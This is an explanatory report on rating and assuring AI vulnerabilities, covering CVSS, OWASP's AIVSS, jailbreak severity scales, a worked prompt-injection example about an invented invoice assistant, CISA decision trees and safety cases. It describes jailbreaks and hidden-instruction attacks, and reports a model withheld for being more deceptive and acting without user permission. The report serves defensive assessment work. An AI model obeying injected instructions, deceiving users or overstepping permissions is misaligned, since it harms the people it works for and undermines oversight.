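In the invented invoice assistant, a hidden instruction gets a false invoice approved. The supplier can send the invoice over the internet, without an account and without an employee clicking anything, and each of these three conditions has a weight of 0.85. The attack corrupts a payment decision, so the integrity weight is 0.56, the highest value. It reveals no data and stops nothing, so the confidentiality and availability weights are zero and the impact comes to 3.6. The remaining input, attack complexity, can be low (0.77) or high (0.44). Low complexity gives a score of 7.5, which counts as high severity, and high complexity gives 5.9, which counts as medium.

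The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) version 3.1 rates attack complexity as "low" or "high", and neither rating fits an attack that works in 2% of tries. It reserves "high" for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, which is the case when a model fails at random. But "high" would cover both an attack that works half the time and one that works once in 5,000 tries. An attacker with unlimited tries will also almost certainly succeed eventually, which is an argument for "low". The assessor has nowhere to enter the attack success rate or the number of tries.

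Version 4.0, from 2023, replaced the formula with a table based on expert judgement and split complexity in two. Attack complexity now covers the effort of getting round built-in defences. A new input, attack requirements, covers conditions such as the possible need to launch an attack several times before it works. This is closer to how a language model fails, but the new input also has only two values and is easy to overlook. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, scores ten attacks on AI agents in its own scoring document. It sets attack requirements to "none" for all ten and counts the trial and error in one of them as attack complexity.

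The damage questions can miss a harm entirely. Suppose a jailbreak gets a public chatbot to explain how to make a poison. The chatbot's data remain secret and unaltered, and the service keeps running. An assessor who reads the questions strictly would find no impact, so the flaw's CVSS score would be zero. An assessor who reads them more loosely could call the answer a loss of integrity, and the score would be much higher.

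The damage an attack does also depends on what the model is connected to. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft holds that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or an automated action, and not on the jailbreak technique alone. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, rates threats by severity and sorts them by the kind of system they apply to.

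Even for ordinary software, a CVSS base score describes how bad an attack could be but doesn't estimate whether anyone will attempt it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites research finding that companies choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone might as well choose at random. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability with a CVE identifier within the next 30 days. That probability can be high even if each attempt seldom works. A jailbreak without a CVE identifier has no EPSS estimate.

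### Scoring attacks on language models

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs* (2024), Bahar and Wazan tested whether established scoring methods suit attacks on language models. They had three language models score 56 published attacks using CVSS and other methods, including DREAD, an older scheme from Microsoft, and averaged the results. The scores hardly varied from one attack to the next, so they would be little help in deciding which attack to deal with first.

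The result has more than one explanation. The permitted answers may be too coarse, as Bahar and Wazan concluded, especially where a method like CVSS fixes them in advance. Most of the attacks are also similar on the attributes CVSS scores, since they arrive over a network as text from someone without special privileges. Averaging across three raters removes some of the variation too.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, accept the finding for single attacks, so they score the whole route an attacker takes. Their example is a hospital assistant that can look up health records. They draw a tree for each of the attacker's possible goals, such as leaking the records. An attacker must gain a foothold, perhaps by posing as a patient or intercepting messages, before injecting a prompt. They give each step a CVSS exploitability score and combine these into a score for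 the route, with rules for steps that are all required, steps that are alternatives, and steps that must happen in order.

This is more useful to the defender, because many attack routes run through the same few points, and one defence there can make all of them harder. For the invoice assistant, the foothold might be a place on the approved supplier list, and a stricter check on new suppliers would hinder every attack that begins with an invoice. But Nagaraja and Bahsi have to assume the CVSS answers for steps that have no CVE entry, and the injection step still has only two levels of complexity. If a new filter cuts the success rate from 30% to 2%, the score for that step will fall only if the two rates are on opposite sides of the threshold between those levels, which is undefined.

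DREAD scores reproducibility, meaning how dependably an attack works. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose CVSS anyway, because DREAD has no standard way of assigning scores and people rarely tie its ratings to CVE entries.

### OWASP's formula for AI agents

OWASP has built an extension of CVSS for AI agents, called AIVSS, which was at version 0.8 in July 2026. AIVSS assumes that an agent makes an ordinary flaw worse. OWASP's example is a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor.

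The assessor rates the agent on ten factors, each at 0, 0.5 or 1. The ratings for the invented invoice assistant might look like this:

| Factor | When it scores 1 | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in critical systems with no human sign-off | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | Acts on broad signals from its surroundings | 0.5 |
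| Non-determinism | Varies widely, with weak guards | 1 |
| Opacity | Leaves no trace of why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps its memory between sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Can switch roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works in a complex network of agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools or code | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **6.5** |

Two equations turn the sum into a score:

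uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working method exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

AIVSS accepts only CVSS 4.0 scores. Suppose the assistant has a flaw that scores 8.0, and a working attack exists. The uplift is 2 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 1.26. Without defences, the total rounds to 9.3 (critical). Partial defences reduce it to 7.7 (high), and strong defences to 6.2 (medium).

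### What the formula does with chance

OWASP writes that assessors of agents need to shift from exploitability to probability, because a flaw may appear only under certain random conditions. But the formula has no input for a measured attack success rate, so a hidden instruction that works in 2% of tries can receive the same score as one that works in 90%.

Non-determinism is the only one of the ten factors directly about chance. In the invoice example, changing it from 0 to 1 raises the factor sum by 1 and the final score by 2 × 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.2 points. Oddly, this factor can make an attack count as more severe because it works less reliably. In one of OWASP's worked cases, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database that a public relations agent consults. OWASP rates non-determinism at only 0.5, partly because this kind of attack works reliably, and the case scores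 8.9, just below critical. With a rating of 1, it would score 9.1.

The score is supposed to rank flaws, but unpredictability is a property of the agent. There is still a case for treating it as dangerous, since a defender can't easily anticipate what the agent will do, but the CVSS part of the formula works the other way. When OWASP scores a slow manipulation of an online assistant's goals, the attacker's trial and error counts as high complexity and lowers the CVSS score, while the assistant's variable responses raise the uplift.

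Defences affect the score far more than chance does. No total can exceed 10, and strong defences multiply it by 0.67, so a flaw with strong defences can never score above 6.7, or rank above medium, however much damage it could do. OWASP's first case, in which an attacker takes over an agent that can run code inside a company, has a CVSS score of 9.4 and would drop to 6.6 with strong defences. The CVSS score is therefore what OWASP calls a "baseline risk floor" only before mitigation. In the invoice example, even partial defences take the score below the original 8.0.

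The choice between "partial" and "strong" needs good evidence. Strong defences must be validated and hold up in operation. A measured attack success rate could help show this, but OWASP doesn't specify what rate would qualify. It describes 0.67 as a provisional value that its designers agreed on and that data from real deployments should eventually replace.

The same precaution can also enter the formula in two places, and a vendor that wants a low score will prefer the one that lowers it more. If the invoice company requires a human signature on every payment, the assessor can lower the score from 9.3 to 9.1 by setting autonomy to 0, or to 6.2 by counting the signature as a strong defence.

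OWASP warns users not to average the scores and to treat all scores within a severity band as equal, because the difference between 5 and 6 isn't the same amount of harm as the difference between 9 and 10. This is sound advice, but the AIVSS formula subtracts CVSS scores from 10 and multiplies the result, as if the distances had a fixed meaning. Treating scores within a band as equal also leaves little to separate the ten worked cases. CVSS rates three of them critical, three high, three medium and one low, while AIVSS rates seven critical and three high, so a company with all ten problems would have seven tied for first priority.

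The uplift can still help an assessor decide what to fix. The slow manipulation of the online assistant has a CVSS score of 2.1 but an AIVSS score of 7.1, so about 70% of its AIVSS score comes from what the agent can do. In such cases OWASP recommends limiting the agent, for example by shortening its memory, because repairing the original flaw would change little. An assessor could use the ten ratings to follow that advice without calculating a score.

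A severity formula can take measurements as inputs. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that collects reports of AI flaws, scores a jailbreak by how widely and how well it works:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

0DIN's formula scores a jailbreak using the shares of vendors, models and subjects on which it succeeds, and its fidelity, which is a percentage rating of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. Other testers could repeat those measurements and check the score. But the formula leaves out how much harm the output could do and how many tries the jailbreak takes.

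### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 a dispute over one jailbreak took a leading AI model off the market for more than two weeks. According to Resilient Cyber, Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new model, and got it to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

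Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could reproduce the same demonstrations, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5. The company described the reported bypass as a borderline case of routine defensive work. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, confirmed that the classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic announced on 30 June that Fable 5 would return.

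The government and the company could agree that a jailbreak existed and still disagree about whether it mattered. Such disagreements will recur, because narrow jailbreaks turn up even in well-defended systems. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's defences had produced no universal jailbreak by January, but that testers had found narrow ones. Anthropic also deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, so some jailbreaks only unlock help that the company would have liked to give.

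In its announcement, Anthropic outlined a severity scale for jailbreaks that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is modelled on CVSS, and Anthropic published a fuller draft in July. It wants the scale to help developers and governments discuss the risk of a jailbreak in consistent terms.

### Two scales for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework closely resembles the July draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that Anthropic may have helped write it, though nobody has confirmed this. Both scales cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

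| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | The Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain; breadth of the gain | Capability gain; capability scope |
| How easily it becomes a threat | Ease of weaponization; discoverability | Ease of deployment; ease of discovery |
| Points | Up to 4 for capability gain | 0 to 3 for each dimension |
| Combination | The sum gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 | A severity score plus a likelihood score gives a rating from low to critical |
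| Special rule | Assessors may raise the level but not lower it | Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling |

**Capability gain** is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available. In Anthropic's draft, the top score goes to output that matches the level of a domain expert or considerably speeds up such experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score drops if the jailbreak produces many answers and only some of them work, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. The Forum gives three points if the jailbroken model is roughly as capable as it would be without safeguards.

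**Breadth**, or scope, is the range of tasks the technique works on. A jailbreak that works on only one target scores zero on both scales. To get the Forum's top mark, the technique must work without a redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

**Ease of weaponization**, or deployment, is the effort needed to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack. The Forum gives no points if an expert has to steer the model throughout, and three if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort. Anthropic's June outline, which Resilient Cyber quotes, came closest to using a success rate. A jailbreak would score high if it worked on the first or second try and low if it needed many retries. But an attacker who scripts the retries instead of typing them by hand may hardly notice the difference between two tries and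 fifty.

**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique. Published jailbreaks get the highest score on both scales. Anthropic gives zero to a technique that took months of specialist work or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, so the severity rises if the finder publishes. The Forum gives zero if the search takes a lot of paid computing, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to find a jailbreak would be useful evidence for this score.

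Adding up points can rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. On the Forum's scale, a well-known jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 and full marks for everything else would total 10. A jailbreak with full marks for gain and scope, but only 1 for each of the other two, would total 8, even though it would be much more dangerous in the hands of a determined attacker. Limiting how high a jailbreak can rank based on its capability gain can correct this. Anthropic's draft instead lets assessors use their judgement to raise a level if, for example, the jailbreak has already exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if nobody will be able to block it soon.

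Neither scale is much use to the invoice company. A supplier who tricks the assistant into approving a payment gains money but no hacking ability, and Anthropic lists fraud as outside the scope of its cyber safeguards. The Forum says a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful and refers such cases to ordinary platform policies and standard security ratings, so the company is back to using CVSS.

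### A rating that changes while the model stays the same

On both scales, a rating depends on what other tools can do on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library that many Java programs use. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model did the same today, the gain would be zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw, and the jailbreak would be rated informational (CJS-0).

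The Forum uses a moving baseline too, so a score of zero in 2026 may mean something different from a zero in 2028. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so the jailbreak scores zero unless the model does it better than the service they can buy.

This makes sense for deciding how urgently to repair one model, since blocking a request on Fable 5 protects nobody if Haiku 4.5 will answer it. But by the same reasoning, the jailbreak that led to the export controls would probably have received a very low rating, because Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could do the same. That rating could be a sensible correction or merely a convenient one, depending on how thorough those tests were.

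A moving baseline can also understate severity when every developer uses it. If five models can all give the same dangerous help, each developer can point to the other four and rate its own jailbreak at zero, although an attacker still gets the help. A developer's severity ratings fall whenever a competitor releases a model with poor safeguards. 0DIN's formula instead gives a jailbreak a higher score if it works on more vendors' models. A rating on either of the newer scales therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison, so that readers can tell whether a score fell because the developer improved its safeguards or because competitors released less safe models.

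### Developers rating their own flaws

Resilient Cyber objected in July that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates would lack credibility, as would a scoring system run by software vendors. It proposed moving the work to an organisation with wider membership, such as OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI. The writer is a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS and so has a stake in where the work goes. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members, alongside US agencies, universities and banks, so a move to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not end it.

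Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly complain that when outside researchers report jailbreaks, developers grade them by criteria the researchers can't see. They want developers to publish those criteria, and the two new scales partly meet that request.

The Forum is open about its industry support. Meserole (2026), its executive director, calls it industry-supported and names its six member companies in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee. The closest either organisation has come to a reply is to invite comments. Anthropic asked academics, civil society and governments to criticise its draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026, plans to test version 1.0 on a range of jailbreaks, and advises against relying on that version in the meantime.

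Comments can improve the criteria, but the developers would still apply them. Software vendors also often score their own flaws under CVSS, but they normally publish the individual ratings behind the score, and the US National Vulnerability Database can publish its own score next to the vendor's. Outsiders will find it harder to score jailbreaks independently, because the technique is often confidential and the Forum's top mark for capability gain requires a comparison with the same model without its safeguards, which usually only the developer can run.

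## Turning measurements into findings and decisions

A severity score helps a company rank flaws, but the invoice company also has to decide which of the assistant's approvals, if any, to pay a clerk to check. For that it needs a finding, which is an assessor's recorded conclusion about what a test showed, how certain the result is, what the flaw could cost and what to do about it.

Suppose testers hide instructions in 200 invoices and the assistant approves four of them. The finding could look like this, with all details invented:

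| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The vendor states that hidden instructions get an invoice approved in at most 1% of tries |
| Conditions | Version 3.2 with the company's own prompt and settings, November 2026; 200 different hidden texts, one try each, by testers who knew the approval rules; a clerk judged every result |
| Observed rate | 4 of 200, or 2%; exact 95% interval about 0.5% to 5% |
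| Exposure | About 100 hostile invoices a month, estimated by the fraud team |
| Consequence | Up to €5,000 per success, the assistant's approval limit; expected loss €10,000 a month, range about €2,700 to €25,000 |
| Recommended action | A clerk checks every invoice above €1,000 |
| Lapses | On 31 March 2027, or when the model, the prompt or the approval limit changes |

The interval has two ends because the company wants to know both how low and how high the rate could be. If the true rate were at the lower end, four or more successes in 200 trials would have only a 2.5% chance, and the same is true of four or fewer if the rate were at the upper end. The vendor's claimed 1% lies within the interval, so the test neither supports nor refutes it. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% would let four or more attacks through in about 14% of such tests.

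The company can still act on the result, because it can estimate what the attacks would cost:

expected loss = hostile invoices per month × success rate × loss per success

At the measured rate, that is 100 × 0.02 × €5,000 = €10,000 a month. Putting both ends of the interval into the same formula gives the range in the table.

### How the interval can change the decision

A clerk who spends two minutes on each of the month's 10,000 invoices needs about 333 hours, which costs €15,000 at €45 an hour. Checking only the 2,000 invoices above €1,000 costs €3,000, and an attacker can then gain at most €1,000 from an invoice that nobody looks at. If the clerk catches every hostile invoice, the total monthly cost of checks and losses is:

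| | True rate 0.5% | True rate 2% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | €2,700 | €10,000 | €25,000 |
| Check invoices above €1,000 | €3,500 | €5,000 | €8,000 |
| Check every invoice | €15,000 | €15,000 | €15,000 |

If the company had to check either everything or nothing, checking nothing would be the better choice at the measured rate of 2%. If the true rate were 5%, though, that choice would cost an extra €10,000 a month. More testing could show which choice is better. For example, 40 successes in 2,000 trials would give the same 2% rate but narrow the interval to about 1.4% to 2.7%. The expected loss without checks would then be between about €7,200 and €13,600, which is less than the cost of checking everything.

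Checking only the larger invoices is the cheapest option unless the true rate is below 0.75%. Even then, it costs at most about €800 more than the best alternative for any rate within the interval, so the extra trials are unnecessary.

The range in the finding reflects only uncertainty about the success rate. The number of hostile invoices, 100, is also an estimate. If the true number could be between 50 and 200, the expected loss without checks could be between about €1,400 and €50,000. Attackers may also adapt to the new check. A supplier who learns of the €1,000 limit can send five small invoices instead of one large one, which would bring the expected loss back to €10,000.

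Even if every estimate were exact, losses would vary from month to month. At a 2% success rate, about 13% of months would pass without a successful attack, and about 5% would have five or more, which could cost €25,000 or more without checks. Expected loss is a poor guide to rare disasters. A 1 in 10,000 chance each month of losing €100 million has the same expected monthly loss of €10,000, but it could bankrupt the company. A finding about such a flaw should therefore state the worst plausible loss as well as the average.

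### From severity scores to decision trees

Few companies can estimate the expected loss for every flaw in their software, and a CVSS score doesn't include an action or a deadline. A decision tree is a compromise between the two. An analyst answers a few fixed questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. If two analysts reach different actions, they can see which answers they disagree on.

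*Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the best-known method of this kind. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created SSVC with CISA in 2019, and CISA then developed its own decision tree for government and critical infrastructure, with four outcomes. "Track" and "Track*" both mean repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for Track*. "Attend" means involving supervisors and repairing it sooner, and "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and repairing it as soon as possible.

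The CISA (2022) guide explains each step, and we can apply it to the invoice assistant. The analyst first determines the state of exploitation: none, a public proof of concept, or active use by attackers. A well-known method of attack counts as a public proof of concept, so hidden text in a document would qualify even if the testers published nothing. Next, the analyst decides whether an attacker can reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to exploiting the flaw. Third, the analyst decides whether the attacker gains total or partial control of the vulnerable component. A supplier who gets one invoice approved has only partial control.

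The last step combines the product's importance to essential work with the harm to people's well-being. If the assistant supports such work at two or more organisations, and the losses are too small to bankrupt anyone, the combined rating is medium. Together, these answers lead to Track, whether or not the attack can be automated. Once criminals start using the attack, the outcome becomes Attend if they can automate it reliably and stays at Track if they can't.

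It is hard to say whether an attack that works 2% of the time can be automated "reliably". One barrier to automation in CISA's guide is a technique that randomly rearranges a program's memory, so that some attacks work only by chance. Hidden instructions also work only some of the time, but a script can repeat them until one succeeds. The answer therefore depends on whether the company would notice the failed attempts before then.

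CISA's definition of control includes an explicit test for chance, which CVSS lacks. It counts a low random chance of total control as partial control, where "low" means that the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. But if attackers can retry freely, CISA's decision tree, like AIVSS, can give the same result for success rates of 2% and 90%, although the expected losses would differ by a factor of 45.

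The tree also has no "unknown" option. Analysts who lack an answer have to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which CISA acknowledges requires reliable historical evidence. Little such evidence exists for a newly released model.

### What BOD 26-04 requires

On 10 June 2026 CISA made a simpler tree compulsory for US federal civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, bases the repair deadline on four questions. Is the system publicly exposed? Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)? Can an attacker automate every step of the attack? Does the attacker gain partial or total control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each of the 16 combinations:

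| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control | Not in KEV | In KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
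| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

In the forensic check, the agency looks for signs that an attacker has already compromised the system. According to CISA's announcement (2026), agencies must also tag all their publicly exposed systems and confirm their exposed internet addresses every quarter. They have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an alert from the law firm Wiley (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 2026).

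A federal agency using the invoice assistant would have trouble answering several of the questions. The KEV catalogue lists flaws by CVE identifier, and few flaws in a model's behaviour have one. The agency would therefore usually have to answer "no" when asked whether hidden instructions are in the catalogue, even if criminals used them every day. CISA publishes the answers on KEV status, automation and control for every CVE identifier, but the agency would have to work out automation and control itself for a flaw without one.

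Public exposure is ambiguous as well. Under the directive, it depends on whether outsiders can reach the system over a public network, which is unclear for an assistant that runs on an internal server but reads invoices that strangers send by email. For prompt injection, the safer answer is "yes" whenever outsiders' text reaches the model. With partial control and no KEV entry, the deadline is 14 days if the agency answers "yes" on both exposure and automation, 60 days if "yes" on only one, and the next major upgrade if "no" on both. The same attack, with the same success rate, could therefore get any of the three deadlines depending on how the agency answers.

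Deadlines are also hard to apply when there is no patch to install, and Brown and colleagues note that the directive does not address such vulnerabilities. The agency could instead restrict what the assistant may do, which would count as a workaround under CISA's 2022 guide. It could also change some of the facts that determine the deadline. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the example of taking a system off the internet. That would do little to protect the assistant if the hostile invoices kept arriving.

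### Why risk depends on the use

The expected loss of €10,000 a month depends on what the company uses the assistant for. Another company might use the same model only to sort its post, where a successful hidden instruction would cause a letter to be misfiled, at a cost of €5 to correct. With the same success rate and 100 hostile letters a month, its expected loss would be €10 a month.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) bases risk assessment on where and how a system will operate. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk combines its probability and severity. An assessor can't estimate either without knowing the operating conditions. Khlaaf therefore borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a car is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a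 highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in a storm.

Her version for AI covers the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, the groups it could treat unfairly, and the assets at stake. For the invoice assistant, the list would include the suppliers who write the invoices, the clerks who rely on the summaries, and the bank account. An assessor who works through the whole list might notice that the assistant rejects more invoices from suppliers who write in Greek, which a test for wrong approvals would miss.

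General-purpose models have no defined domain. Khlaaf calls their evaluation "intractable" because they have too many possible uses and risks. She concludes that each intended use needs its own assessment, and compares this to aviation, where authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

The case for separate assessments is convincing for products like the invoice assistant, but less so for deliberate misuse. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a weapon is using it in a way the developer never intended, so an assessment of each intended use could miss it. A developer can cover such misuse by treating public access as a separate domain, with misuse among its hazards. The developer can then assess a few severe hazards without listing every use, though this still doesn't produce a general certificate of safety.

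Khlaaf also objects to measuring software safety through random failures, because software failures are systematic and come from the design. A 2% success rate doesn't explain why the assistant obeys hidden text, but the company's losses depend on that rate, and testers can estimate it once the assistant's use is fixed. Deciding which rates are worth measuring first requires a hazard analysis.

### Joining findings into an assurance case

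One finding rarely settles whether a system is acceptable. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases for the most advanced AI models, to help developers decide whether to deploy a system and regulators check compliance. Writing out the argument also makes its weak points easier to find.

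For the invoice assistant, the main claim might be that wrong payments will cost at most about €15,000 a month on average, with a clerk checking everything above €1,000. The argument could rest on three premises:

- **Honest invoices.** The assistant wrongly approves at most 0.1% of them, with 95% confidence after 2,995 tests without a failure. Ten errors a month of at most €1,000 each would cost €10,000.
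- **Hidden instructions.** They work at most 5% of the time, with 97.5% confidence, because only the upper end of the two-sided interval matters here. With 100 hostile invoices, the cost is about €5,000.
- **Exposure.** No more than 100 hostile invoices arrive each month. The fraud team is 90% sure of this.

The main claim needs all three premises, so in the worst case their doubts add up to 5% + 2.5% + 10% = 17.5%. This leaves at least 82.5% confidence in the whole argument, even if the doubts are related. Copying the 95% from the first test report into the conclusion would be a mistake. Further testing of the assistant could not raise the guaranteed figure above 90%, because the fraud team's 10% doubt would remain, so the company would do better to count its hostile invoices. The sum is a rough guide because it mixes a test's confidence level with a person's degree of belief, but it shows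 which premise contributes the most doubt.

Several independent supports for an argument can also reduce doubt about it. But two safeguards, like two versions of a program, may fail on the same inputs, so an assurance case that relies on several layers of protection needs evidence of how often they fail together.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

This matters for OpenAI, which has begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, presents them as a new process alongside stronger requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour during training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The company relies mainly on containment and monitoring during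 training, and more on the model's alignment and system-level controls after deployment. It uses several layers so that if one fails, the others can prevent or limit harm.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI also requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. A central service checks whether each job may continue and can cut off the job's access to the model.

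In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the guidelines call for written dissents, approval by senior leaders and an account of the remaining risks. Mowshowitz considers them a good list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The list is useful, but a complete set of documents doesn't by itself establish that the main claim follows from the evidence.

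Test results nevertheless led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

### Assessment by outsiders

A developer that writes its own assurance case has an interest in the conclusion. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed and tested a method for outside assessors. It covers how an organisation built its system and what the system does. Assessors use a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each group involved (including managers, developers, users and people affected by the system), a rubric for comparing the system with best practice, and a report template with recommendations.

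The researchers applied the method to two working systems, a large company's tool for tagging business documents and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They found early evidence that the method was comprehensive, usable in both organisations and able to identify problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

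Both trials are evidence that the method can find problems, but how many it misses is still unknown. The method's designers ran both trials themselves, so others may find it harder to use. Kim and colleagues did not try to show that a better development process causes better outcomes, and they call for larger and longer studies.

Outside assessors also depend on the access they get. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations that will work with its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and will judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behaviour. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models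 during training.

Critics consider this access too narrow. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The restrictions would seriously hinder a method like Kim and colleagues', which relies on interviewing everyone responsible for the system.

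## How performance and vulnerability change after release

The finding on the hypothetical invoice assistant lapses if the company changes the model, the prompt or the approval limit. It also lapses on 31 March 2027 even if the company changes nothing, because the measured rates depend on things outside its control. In the formula p = Σ D(x) · q(x), the mix of inputs D(x) can shift, and q(x), the chance of an unacceptable result on a particular input, can change if the right answer, the model or the computers running it change. Attackers can also get better at choosing their inputs. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the US Defense Department's AI office, therefore makes any declaration of assurance depend on continued work to maintain it.

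### New kinds of input

A different mix of inputs can raise the failure rate of an unchanged model, as the photographed invoices did. The mix can shift because the world changes or because a worn-out camera takes worse pictures. Operators can also change the mix by using the system somewhere new.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began to offer freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five more such events followed on 19 April. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes the May events to software that didn't recognise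 the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, others that encounter the same cones will probably misread them too. Seven events in one day are therefore weaker evidence of the failure rate than seven at unrelated sites would be. The filing also doesn't give the number of construction zones the cars handled correctly, so outsiders can't calculate a failure probability from the 13 events.

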